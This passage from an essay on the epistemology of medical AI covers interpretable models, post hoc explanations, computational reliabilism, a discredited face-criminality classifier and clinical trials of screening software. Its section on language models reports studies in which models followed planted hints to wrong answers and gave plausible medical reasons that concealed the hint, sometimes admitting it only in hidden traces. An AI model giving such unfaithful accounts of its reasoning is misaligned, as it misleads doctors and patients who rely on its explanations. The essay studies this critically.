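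Caruana's results support her, but they leave out the neural networks that started the argument. The additive model with pairs had the highest AUC in the table's pneumonia column and nearly tied for first in the other. If the neural networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, their AUC was around 0.863, slightly above the additive model's 0.858. Given 1,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the network would rank about five more pairs correctly. That is a small loss of accuracy in exchange for being able to find the asthma rule. On the other 1990s data set the networks had a much wider lead, and Caruana and colleagues do not report how an additive model would have done there.

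Logistic regression may also have been at a disadvantage because medical experts had cut its continuous features into bands, such as ages 40 to 54. When Caruana and colleagues gave their own model the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01, so most of their model's advantage over logistic regression seems to have come from smoother curves.

The pneumonia model has 56 curves and heat maps, and a doctor could look through them all. The model that predicts hospital readmission has more than 4,000, which nobody will read, so Caruana and colleagues list the handful that contributed most to a given patient's prediction. One patient with a 93% predicted risk had already been an inpatient 40 times, 19 of them in the past year. A doctor can make sense of that, but a strange rule about a rare condition could go unnoticed for years among the thousands of other curves and heat maps.

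Rudin's case is less settled for scans and other images. She and a co-author cite studies that made deep learning models more interpretable without much loss of accuracy, and they suggest that people have rarely tried to do this. That may be true and is a reason to try, but it isn't enough reason to expect success.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that interpretability can be worth a loss of accuracy anyway. Clinicians may refuse to use a program they cannot understand, and then nobody benefits from its accuracy. They cite research in which experts kept rejecting good algorithms after seeing them make small mistakes, especially when the algorithms seemed opaque. They also point out that better diagnosis does not guarantee better health, which depends on what doctors and patients do with the result. Preferring the more accurate black box could therefore be a lethal prejudice too.

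I find the argument half convincing. It shows that accuracy alone doesn't determine which program will help patients more, and trials that compare outcomes would include the effect of doctors' reluctance. But Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard don't cite a trial in which patients did better with a less accurate, more readable program. They also mention a study in which members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields. If doctors' distrust is mistaken, training them might be better than using a less accurate program.

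### Explanations added afterwards

Where no readable model is good enough, developers often attach a post hoc explanation to the black box. Two groups of medical AI researchers criticised this practice in 2021. Babic and colleagues, in *Science*, called such explanations "fool's gold". They argued that a second program which only approximates the first gives users a rationalisation, which satisfies the wish to ask questions without improving anyone's understanding. Ghassemi and colleagues, in *The Lancet Digital Health*, thought explanations could help people study a model's general behaviour but not help a doctor decide about one patient, because she can judge only by intuition whether the explanation is sensible. If a heat map highlights the kidney on a scan, she cannot know that the program has recognised a kidney.

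Cinà and colleagues answer that the problem mostly concerns images. When an explanation names a patient's weight and blood sugar, a doctor understands those inputs and can ask whether they should matter. Asthma in a pneumonia record is the same kind of input. An accurate explanation of the neural network would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and a lung specialist would have objected.

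It is less certain that the explanation would have worked. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) reports a mathematical result that popular explanation methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. In another study, some methods produced reassuring explanations of untrained models. Researchers have also found that post hoc explanations may fail to reveal a false correlation that the user does not already suspect, which is the kind the pneumonia researchers feared.

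Hatherley, who listed the weaknesses of these methods in 2022, defended them in 2026 with two other philosophers. The three cite an experiment in which people who saw such explanations became better at predicting how a model's output would change when the input changed. In the lung lesion study described earlier, the extra accuracy came from radiologists following the program more often when it was right and overruling it more often when it was wrong. Patients also rely on human experts' accounts of their own judgements, which are often inaccurate too.

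Hatherley and colleagues also distinguish a good justification from a true account of causes. A manager might reject a proposal, citing a lack of money, while privately worrying about their own job. The lack of money justifies the rejection whatever the manager's motive. But they concede that it is a poor guide to how the manager will act, since the manager would still reject the proposal if the money became available. This is a serious limit for a doctor, because an explanation that fits today's patient but did not drive the output does not help her predict what the program will do with the next one.

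Oh's defence concerns science rather than the clinic and avoids this difficulty. A post hoc explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which researchers then test by other means. If they used an explanation this way on the pneumonia network, it would only have to raise the suspicion about asthma.

### Reasons that language models give

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write out reasons along with their answers. Unlike a saliency map, these reasons come from the same program as the answer and read like a doctor's notes. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. They usually check this by changing something in the question and seeing what effect that has.

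*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The models got between 86% and 92% right. For each answer, the model listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about one removal in ten changed the answer.

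They also added a hint to the question that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two models almost never did. A doctor reading the other explanations would have found a medical argument for a wrong answer and no mention of the hint. Ten laypeople who rated the models' replies to real patients' questions found all three about equally trustworthy, while five physicians saw clear differences in quality.

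Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models, most of them small or older, with 150 exam questions. Each model cited clinical concepts as the basis for its answer, and the researchers deleted mentions of them from the question, one concept at a time. Only 23.3% of these deletions changed the answer, with a lower share for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%). Pairs of models agreed on the answer 81% of the time but shared under 9% of the concepts they cited, so agreement between two models is weaker confirmation than it looks.

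These figures are easy to over-interpret. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a good doctor who had given her reasons honestly would also reach the same answer with one clue missing. That could explain why correct answers came out worse. It is also hard to see what there was to delete in Bolla and colleagues' worked example, where two of the concepts counted as real causes are a syndrome and a hormone deficiency that the case summary never mentions. Afolabi and colleagues say that removing steps helped the models more often than it hurt them, but accuracy fell slightly for all three. They measured help only on questions that a model had first got wrong, and GPT-5 had only eight of those.

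The hint tests are better evidence, because a model that switches to the hinted answer has plainly used the hint. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching the text for a mention can also mislead in the other direction, because a model may bring up the hint while checking its answer without having relied on it.

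Findings about faithfulness also depend on which part of a model's output researchers examine. Many recent models write a long working trace before the reply that the user sees. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares the two in models from several families that had received hints. Faithfulness varied a good deal between models, and the gap between trace and reply was very large in three of them. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its replies. Step-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale each acknowledged it in 97.8% of their traces, but in only 3.0% and 5.3% of their replies, respectively. A hospital that kept these models' traces could usually find out that the hint had played a part, but a person reading only the reply would rarely see this.

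*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tests whether a model's explanation helps another program predict how the model will answer a related question, such as one about a heart patient with slightly different details. The explanations helped for every model in the study, and a model's own explanations carried information that an outside observer could not supply. Such predictions are close to what a doctor needs, since she wants to know how the model will assess her next patient. Still, stated reasons seem to be informative on average but unreliable for the individual patients she has to make decisions about.

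Grading a model's stated reasons more carefully would not show whether they were its actual reasons. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of such grading schemes, points out that a checklist can verify what a model states but not why it states it. The review also cites 2025 work that found models inventing justifications on ordinary questions, with no planted hints, at rates that varied widely between models.

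A doctor can still use the reasons a model gives. Suppose it advises sending a pneumonia patient home because he is under 50 and his oxygen level is normal. She can check both facts, and they count in favour of sending him home whether or not the model relied on them. But if his asthma had lowered the predicted risk and the reply left it out, she could not tell from those two reasons. To find out, she would have to delete the asthma from the record and ask again.

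## Software that claimed to recognise criminals by their faces, and computational reliabilism

According to computational reliabilism, a doctor who cannot count on explanations of a black box is still entitled to believe its output if she can establish that it is reliable. The philosopher Juan Durán has developed this view since 2018, partly with Nico Formanek and Karin Jongsma. A program that sorted photographs of men into criminals and non-criminals is a difficult case for the view, because it scored very well, yet Durán thinks nobody was justified in believing its results.

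### Believing what a reliable process produces

Computational reliabilism adapts process reliabilism, a theory the American philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. According to Goldman, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Unlike wishful thinking, looking at a nearby object in good light is such a process. The believer doesn't have to know why the process works, so a child who sees a dog in the garden is justified in believing it is there even if she knows nothing about optics. Goldman compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but if a reliable machine made the cup, the next one is more likely to be good too.

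Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the theory to computer simulations, such as those that forecast epidemics. A simulation runs through far more steps than a person could check. If justification required checking them all, nobody could be justified in believing the result. Durán and Formanek drop that requirement and offer a comparison of probabilities instead:

A reliable process is more likely to produce trustworthy results next time than an unreliable process that got its first results right by luck.

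The inequality says little by itself. It would hold if the two probabilities were 0.55 and 0.50, and it does not help anyone find out which processes are reliable. For that, Durán and Formanek rely on four kinds of evidence, which Durán later calls reliability indicators:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
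- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree. Two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy, for example, agreed closely on when it would peak, but one had 5% to 10% more of the population falling ill.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Programmers keep methods that have worked and drop those that have failed.
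- Expert knowledge. Experts choose the assumptions that go into a simulation and judge whether its results fall in a sensible range.

Durán and Jongsma applied the view to medicine. They imagine a black box called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses for different cancers. They argue that medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because a reliable system produced it. They keep the four indicators, emphasise expert knowledge because medicine depends heavily on it, and add transparency as a further indicator.

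Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to algorithms in science generally. He says a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and that a reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time. By this he means that it tends to be right over an appropriate range of cases. A good record may reflect this tendency but does not guarantee it. He sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. Technical performance covers accuracy, testing and the handling of data. Computer-based scientific practice covers how far experts have built accepted concepts and theories into the system. The social construction of reliability covers how other people debate, repeat and test the results.

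His model case is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Its search method had worked well elsewhere, and its makers had built in what biologists knew about genes, diseases and drugs. When other doctors warned that baricitinib might weaken patients' defences against viruses, the researchers who had proposed it accepted limits on who should take it, and research on the drug continued.

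### The regress argument

Durán and Jongsma turn to reliability because they think explaining a black box only moves the problem to the explanation. Suppose a hospital uses a black box to diagnose skin cancer and adds a second program that produces a heat map of the mole. The map gives the doctor a reason to believe the diagnosis only if she believes the second program describes the first correctly. But she cannot follow the second program either, and it may have ignored something that mattered. A third program to explain the second would raise the same doubt.

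The argument doesn't apply to interpretable models. A doctor who reads the curves of Caruana's pneumonia model is looking at the model itself, so she needs no second program to explain it. The argument is also weaker than it seems against post hoc explanations, because researchers can test an explaining program by how well it predicts the black box's outputs, and a reliabilist should accept that kind of evidence.

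Computational reliabilism also faces its own regress. Durán and Formanek, unlike Goldman, ask people to show that their methods are reliable, because scientists demand reasons for trusting a method. The evidence for reliability must itself come from reliable methods, which need evidence in turn. For instance, a simulation that uses random numbers is only as reliable as the program that generates them. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

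### The face classifier

Two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, wrote the program that Durán uses as a test case. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) reprints their original paper and answers its critics. Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or scars, and labelled 730 of the men criminals and 1,126 non-criminals. After cropping each picture to the face and upper neck and converting it to shades of grey, they trained four programs to tell the groups apart. The best was a convolutional neural network, a kind of deep learning program for images. They tested each program on pictures not used in its training, and repeated this with many different splits of the data.

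The network classified 89.51% of the photographs correctly, compared with the 61% it would have got right by calling every man a non-criminal. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranked criminals above non-criminals, was 0.954. Wu and Zhang wrote that their results established the validity of inferring criminality from faces. They also announced a "law of normality", which holds that the faces of law-abiding men resemble each other more than criminals' faces do.

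They did try to find faults in this result. When they assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took to show that the network had not memorised its training pictures. They also worried that the network might be detecting traces of different cameras, so they added random speckle to the photographs to hide them. Accuracy fell to 82.65% with a little speckle and to 76.88% when the speckle was visible, which they thought was still good.

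Neither check deals with the main problem, which is that the two sets of photographs came from different sources. Wu and Zhang took the non-criminals' pictures from the internet, mostly from the websites of organisations such as estate agencies and law firms, and the criminals' pictures from police authorities. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, point out that any difference between the two sources coincides perfectly with the labels. The network may therefore have learned to recognise where a photograph came from. Assigning the labels at random breaks their link with the sources as well as with criminality, so the network would fail that test whichever of the two it had learned. Accuracy fell after Wu and Zhang added speckle, as one would expect if camera traces had helped the network, although speckle also hides details of the face.

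Bowyer and colleagues showed how easily such an error arises. They took 1,721 police mugshots and 1,721 ordinary photographs from another collection, and trained a simple program on 60% of them. The program then distinguished the remaining mugshots from the ordinary photographs with 95.86% accuracy. They also gave it 689 faces from a third collection, which they expected to include almost nobody with a conviction, and it labelled 63% of them criminal. The mugshots came from the police collection used in an earlier paper that claimed 97% accuracy at recognising criminals. Its authors agreed to retract that paper.

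Wu and Zhang's labels were doubtful too. Of their 730 "criminals", 330 were wanted suspects. In their reply, they admit that treating convictions as the plain truth was a serious oversight. They also say they could not control for the men's social class, and would expect the program to do worse if they could.

They strongly oppose any practical use of their method, and their own arithmetic gives one reason. They assume that 0.36% of men are criminals, that the program flags 89% of them, and that it wrongly flags 7% of everyone else. Among 100,000 men, it would flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and about 6,975 of the 99,640 others. Only 4.39% of the flagged men would be criminals, yet about 93% of the program's verdicts on all 100,000 men would be correct. A program can therefore be right most of the time, as Durán's definition requires, even when nearly all its accusations are false.

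### Whether the verdict follows from reliability

Durán hardly uses this evidence. He doubts that the network would do as well on larger and more varied data, but his main complaint is that it has no connection with what researchers know about crime. What counts as a crime depends on laws, and explaining crime takes psychology and social science, but Wu and Zhang built none of this into the network. Only its technical performance supports it. Durán concludes that, however accurate the network is, Wu and Zhang have no justification for believing that a man is a criminal from his face alone.

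The last clause does not fit his definition. If a reliable algorithm is one that gives true outputs most of the time, a program that was accurate enough over the right range of faces would be reliable even without a theory behind it. If no amount of accuracy would be enough, the verdict depends on something besides reliability, namely reasons drawn from the study of crime. Critics of black boxes have asked for something close to this, since they also think a good track record cannot replace reasons that bear on the case.

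A reliabilist could avoid this by treating knowledge of the subject as evidence about reliability. Bowyer and colleagues ask the reader to imagine photographs of one man before he has thought of any crime, after he has decided on one, after he has committed it, and after his conviction. The correct label changes at some point, but his face doesn't have to. They add that marijuana use is illegal under American federal law but legal in some states, so whether someone is a criminal can depend on where he lives. Anyone who knows this should suspect that a classifier's high score on faces comes from a flaw in the data, and should look for it. Bowyer and colleagues found one without examining the inside of any network. On this reading, the classifier is unreliable in the ordinary sense, because it would often be wrong about new faces, and knowledge of the subject only helped people find the flaw.

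This defence is better than Durán's own, but it would also cast suspicion on a medical program that had found a real sign of illness doctors had never noticed. Durán accepts that such programs could be trusted. He imagines a version of BenevolentAI that only analyses data, with no biology built in, and says researchers could believe its suggestion once clinical trials had supported it. For faces, Bowyer and colleagues suggest that a more convincing experiment would use identical twins, one with a criminal record and one without. They think any program that claims to recognise criminals by their faces is doomed to fail, but if one did pass this test, a reliabilist would have to take it seriously.

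It also matters which belief the program is supposed to justify. The network gave good grounds for believing that a photograph resembled the police pictures, and that belief would usually have been right, but it gave no good grounds for believing that the man was a criminal. Durán compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the movements of the planets well although it put the Earth at the centre. But an astronomer who used Ptolemy's tables was entitled to expect a planet where they placed it, even though he was wrong about why it would be there.

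Durán also holds that transparency would not have helped, because justifying an output by the functions that produced it is circular. Wu and Zhang's paper suggests otherwise. They used another method to find the features that best separated the two groups. The criminals' upper lips curved about 23% more, the angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth was about 20% smaller, and the inner corners of their eyes were about 6% closer together. Wu and Zhang did not take these findings as a warning. But critics who looked at the typical faces printed in the paper suspected that the network was only telling smiling men from unsmiling ones, which would fit the mouth measurements. Wu and Zhang answered that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, only more relaxed faces. Whether or not the critics were right, the printed faces and measurements gave them something specific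 to question, which an AUC alone would not have done.

### Reliable in New York, less so in Copenhagen

Doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. Durán describes it as successful in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark adopted it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched, or nearly matched, what the local doctors thought best. He concludes that an algorithm may be only locally reliable, because its builders' habits and assumptions suit one setting and not another. Durán and Jongsma make the same point about Sloan Kettering and the Rigshospitalet, a hospital in Copenhagen.

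The example shows that a program with a good record in one place may not do well in another, but it is less clear what this program was reliable at. Agreement with local doctors is a proxy for good treatment. If doctors in New York and Copenhagen prefer different drugs, a program trained in New York will often recommend different drugs from those Danish doctors choose, even if its advice would help Danish patients just as much. The program's success in the United States is also doubtful, since Durán himself cites press reports that IBM had exaggerated its claims and that internal documents described some of the program's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect.

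Watson's problem is a version of what philosophers call the generality problem. Any output belongs to many classes of outputs, and the system may be reliable for some of them and not others. For example, an ECG program may raise an alarm for a patient with atrial fibrillation. In the test that Bollmann and colleagues reported, the program was right about most patients, but most of its alarms were wrong. Its record for patients with atrial fibrillation may be different again. Reliabilists have to say which of these records determines whether the doctor is justified in believing the alarm.

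Some philosophers answer that a process should be identified by its algorithm and settings. Software has a definite algorithm and settings, but these don't determine the range of cases over which to judge its reliability. Bowyer and colleagues' program was 96% accurate on its test pictures, but with the same settings it classified most of a new group as criminal. Durán's phrase "an appropriate range of cases" doesn't solve the problem either, because it doesn't specify what makes a range appropriate.

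*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) agrees with Durán that transparency should not be required, but makes a related criticism, that his view does not distinguish "ensemble-reliability" from "use-reliability". As the second term suggests, a hospital should ask how the system performs in the use the hospital intends.

In practice a doctor could use the program's results for the patients most like the one she is treating, provided there are enough of them. If the program was right about 8 of 10 such patients, the usual 95% confidence interval for its success rate in that group runs from about 44% to 97%. A wider group would give a more precise figure that is less relevant to her patient. No theory of justification can remove this trade-off, though testing on more patients of each kind reduces it.

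### When the indicators disagree

The face classifier did well on technical performance and badly on scientific practice. Durán treated the poor scientific practice as decisive, but he has no general rule for resolving conflicts between indicators. He says that an indicator's weight depends on the context and on the values and goals at stake, and he concedes that he cannot fully say which indicators take precedence.

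Durán and Formanek had gone a little further and ranked verification and validation above expert knowledge, because these methods rest on mathematics while experts can be idiosyncratic. They accepted that experts count for more in climate science, where there is little data to test against. The ranking matters a great deal in medicine. The surgeons who performed radical mastectomies were experts, and it took trials to show that they were wrong. If expert opinion had the same weight as a trial, computational reliabilism would have supported them.

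Critics of the medical version raised similar worries. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply that they never meant to offer a complete list or a fixed ranking of indicators, and that others can add and rank them. They accept one critic's suggestion that measures of a system's uncertainty could be another indicator. This makes the view flexible, but a doctor whose indicators conflict still doesn't know what to believe.

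Durán's later paper does suggest a partial rule. He says that technical performance and scientific practice are each necessary for reliability but not sufficient, so failure on either would be enough to reject a system. The rule excludes the face classifier, but it is too strict for the imagined drug finder with no biology built in, which Durán is willing to trust after clinical trials. He also uses the pneumonia case to show that meeting both conditions is not enough, since doctors found that system unreliable although its predictions were statistically accurate.

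The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that a few egregious mistakes, however rare, can undo an algorithm's claim to reliability. In *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, Durán replies by setting out conditions meant to prevent such errors. To see why prevention matters, suppose the dose AI gives one patient in 1,000 a lethal dose and is otherwise perfect. A test on 1,000 patients would miss the error with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A doctor who believed every dose was right would be correct 99.9% of the time, but acting on that belief without a limit on the dose would be reckless.

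Durán's own example of unreliable software is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses because of software faults. He blames inadequate testing, cryptic error messages, poorly trained operators and the lack of any backup that could stop the machine when the software failed. Engineers could have found most of these faults without following every step of the program.

### Who has to see the evidence

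A doctor may be unable to inspect the indicators. About 400 of Wu and Zhang's criminal photographs came from a city police department under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders could not examine the collection. Makers of medical software may also keep their test data secret. Durán grants that people cannot always access the indicators, and says this limits what they can claim about an algorithm's reliability.

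On Goldman's theory, if the program is reliable, the doctor's belief is justified despite her ignorance, just like that of the child who sees the dog. This is hard to accept for a hospital, where one doctor might follow a reliable program because she has read its test results and another might follow it because a salesman was charming. Goldman's followers may say that the second doctor's real method is trusting salesmen, which is unreliable, but then they face the generality problem again. Computational reliabilism handles this case better, because Durán and Formanek expect researchers to give reasons for trusting a method.

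The philosophers John Symons and Ramón Alvarado made this point about simulations in 2019, arguing that science has stricter norms than everyday belief and that trust in a simulation should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory. Durán's indicators now include all three, so the remaining disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, distinguishes three aims in recent uses of the view: getting around opacity, justifying beliefs about the reliability of computational processes and their results, and reassuring people that trust is possible. Achieving one would not guarantee the others. For example, test results might justify an engineer's belief in a program without reassuring a patient who has never heard of them.

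Durán and Jongsma do not expect doctors to be programmers, but in their reply to critics they say that doctors should at least understand the input data and its quality, and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable for the diagnostic procedure. The second demand may be the harder one, given the evidence that clinicians struggle to spot inaccurate AI predictions. It would be sensible for independent testers, rather than doctors, to examine the indicators and publish what they find, including the kinds of patient for whom the program does badly.

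### From a justified belief to a justified treatment

In *Why reliabilism is not enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) think that most people who rely on machine learning already accept reliabilism without saying so. They argue that reliabilism cannot supply the moral justification that some uses of a model require, and that in those cases people have to surround the model's outputs with a moral "wrapper" of robust human processes.

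Durán and Jongsma accept this, and the face classifier illustrates the gap between belief and action. Even if a future program passed the twin test, the police could not arrest a man because of his face, since the photograph would not show that he had done anything. Smart and colleagues' objection therefore applies to people who treat a good record as permission to use a system, rather than to computational reliabilism as Durán and Jongsma present it.

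Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, accept the distinction but doubt that belief and moral judgment are always separate in medicine. A program that diagnoses an illness may contain assumptions about what a normal or healthy body is. One that recommends chemotherapy may reflect judgments about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, and neither doctor nor patient can find out what those judgments are.

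Dose-AI is open to the same objection. Durán and Jongsma speak of believing that a dose is right, as if this were a matter of fact. A higher dose may kill more of the tumour but cause worse side effects, and patients differ about which matters more to them. If the program learned from doses that doctors chose, it also learned their preferences. We could measure how often it agreed with those doctors, or how long patients lived, but neither would settle which dose is right for a patient who cares most about avoiding nausea. Reliability can justify only the narrower belief that a dose has certain likely effects. Durán and Jongsma come close to saying this when they suggest that such systems should rank several treatments, with information about risks, instead of presenting only one.

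In their reply to critics, they concede that it is still an open question how much weight black boxes should have in treatment decisions. They say medical AI should be understood as a technology together with the people who use it, and that doctors are responsible for preventing harm as well as answering for it afterwards. They do not address the example of the chemotherapy program with hidden values. They also do not resolve an inconsistency that Véliz and colleagues noticed in the first paper, which presents computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency but also calls transparency necessary for establishing that a black box is reliable. The reply repeats that computational reliabilism does not require anyone to open the algorithm.

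Véliz and colleagues also point out that reliability can lapse over time. They imagine a black box that judges how serious a patient's cancer is and has learned that people in one postcode, near a toxic factory, tend to have dangerous tumours. The factory closes, but five years later the program still overestimates the danger for patients who live there, so some have operations they do not need. These errors are hard to notice because a surgeon cannot see whether a removed tumour would ever have caused harm, and when the patient recovers, the operation appears to have worked.

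They conclude that only randomised trials could reveal the overtreatment, not Durán and Jongsma's indicators. Durán and Jongsma let others add indicators, so their view could include such trials and rank them first, which would bring it close to London's. Durán's later paper already asks for clinical trials before anyone believes a drug suggestion based on data analysis alone. But those trials would test the drug, and the patients near the factory would need a trial of the program.

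## Breast screening and sepsis alerts, where reliability was tested

London accepts acting on an unexplained output once prospective trials have shown that the practice helps patients. Few programs have gone through such a trial. Swedish researchers ran one on software that helps radiologists read mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. In the United States, hundreds of hospitals were already using a sepsis alert when independent researchers published a large test of it. In both cases, the doctor sees a score but cannot follow how the software produced it.

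### The Swedish trial

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's national screening programme. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether a program called Transpara could safely reduce their workload. Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see every score and, on examinations that scored 8 or more, marks on the suspicious spots.

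Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe the trial's design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Women aged 40 to 80 at four Swedish sites took part unless they opted out. After the radiographer had taken the images, a computer assigned each examination to the software group or the ordinary group. The radiologists knew the assignment, but the women and radiographers did not. The researchers had decided beforehand that the software group would need a detection rate above 3 cancers per 1,000 women to count as safe. When they checked the results after 80,000 women had enrolled, the rate was 6.1, so the trial continued.

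By December 2022, 105,934 women had joined the trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many cancers screening found and how many readings it took. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

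| | With the software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The software group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women. The false-alarm rate was nearly the same in both groups.

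MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not much worse than the old one, and for interval cancers it allowed a margin of 20%. The software group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that interval is just inside the margin, so the software passed. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that the software reduces interval cancers. A panel writing in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also calls the drop non-significant, though it welcomes the results.

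The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without it, so sensitivity with the software was 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%. Radiologists using the software found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may account for part of the gap. The rest probably consists of cancers that would not have been noticed within two years. Some of those would have become dangerous later, and others might never have harmed anyone, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.

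Hernström and colleagues give reasons to think that most of the extra finds were worthwhile. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, mostly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. About half of those were the highest grade, and the number of lowest-grade ones did not increase. This is good indirect evidence, but direct evidence would be fewer deaths from breast cancer, which the three papers do not report and which would take many more years to measure.

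### What MASAI tested

The MASAI trial compared two ways of organising radiologists' work. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial doesn't support letting software clear women by itself.

The trial does support one decision that rests on an unexplained score. When the software marked a spot, a radiologist could look at it and disagree. A score of 4 gave her nothing similar to check, yet it meant that no second radiologist would read the images. Nobody could tell the woman why her mammogram had scored 4, but the hospital could tell her that, under this rule, radiologists found more cancers and missed no more than the trial's margin allowed. A psychiatrist can similarly tell a patient that lithium helps without being able to explain fully how.

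The evidence comes from radiologists in one part of Sweden using version 1.7.0 of one product. Lång and colleagues did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so nobody can tell from the trial whether the procedure works equally well for different groups. Radiologists who know the score is low may look less carefully, and those elsewhere may rely on the score more than the Swedes did. Women joined the trial in 2021 and 2022, but the result for interval cancers came out only in 2026. A hospital that buys the product now should ask whether it is getting the version the trial tested. Stier raised this concern about software that changes.

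### An eye test with no doctor

Researchers had already tested an unexplained program, IDx-DR, that gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. It checks photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye, for diabetic retinopathy. This is damage caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of diabetic retinopathy at primary care clinics. The researchers compared the program's results with more detailed images of the same eyes, which a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded.

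The researchers had set targets in advance: sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5%. The program reached 87.2% and 90.7%, and could use the images of 96.1% of the patients. About 24% of the participants had the disease, so these figures imply that roughly three in four positive results were correct. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target.

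In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it and, unusually, takes on contractual liability for it. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes two later studies. In one, a rival program called EyeArt caught 95.7% of the cases that needed referral in 30,405 consecutive English screening episodes. In the other, a randomised trial called ACCESS, an autonomous program raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%.

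ACCESS measured whether patients had their eyes tested, which accuracy figures leave out. A test given during an ordinary appointment can do more good than a more accurate one in another building that the patient never visits. ACCESS did not show that fewer people lose their sight as a result, but the case that they would is strong, since doctors already know that regular screening prevents most blindness from diabetes.

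Much of the later evidence comes from the manufacturers. Digital Diagnostics paid for the 2023 study in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, which tested a successor to IDx-DR with a cheaper, handheld camera. The researchers planned it with advice from the FDA and registered their endpoints publicly, but only on 29 March, 26 days after they began enrolling patients. Staff of another maker, AEYE Health, wrote much of Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, which covers three studies of the company's own product. This doesn't disqualify the results, since drug companies also run most trials of their own drugs, but it is a reason to want independent tests as well.

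### The sepsis alert

About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. Doctors can treat it if they recognise it early, but the first signs are vague. Epic Systems, which makes the electronic record software that many American hospitals use, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model calculates a score from a patient's record every 15 minutes, and a high score sets off an alert. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

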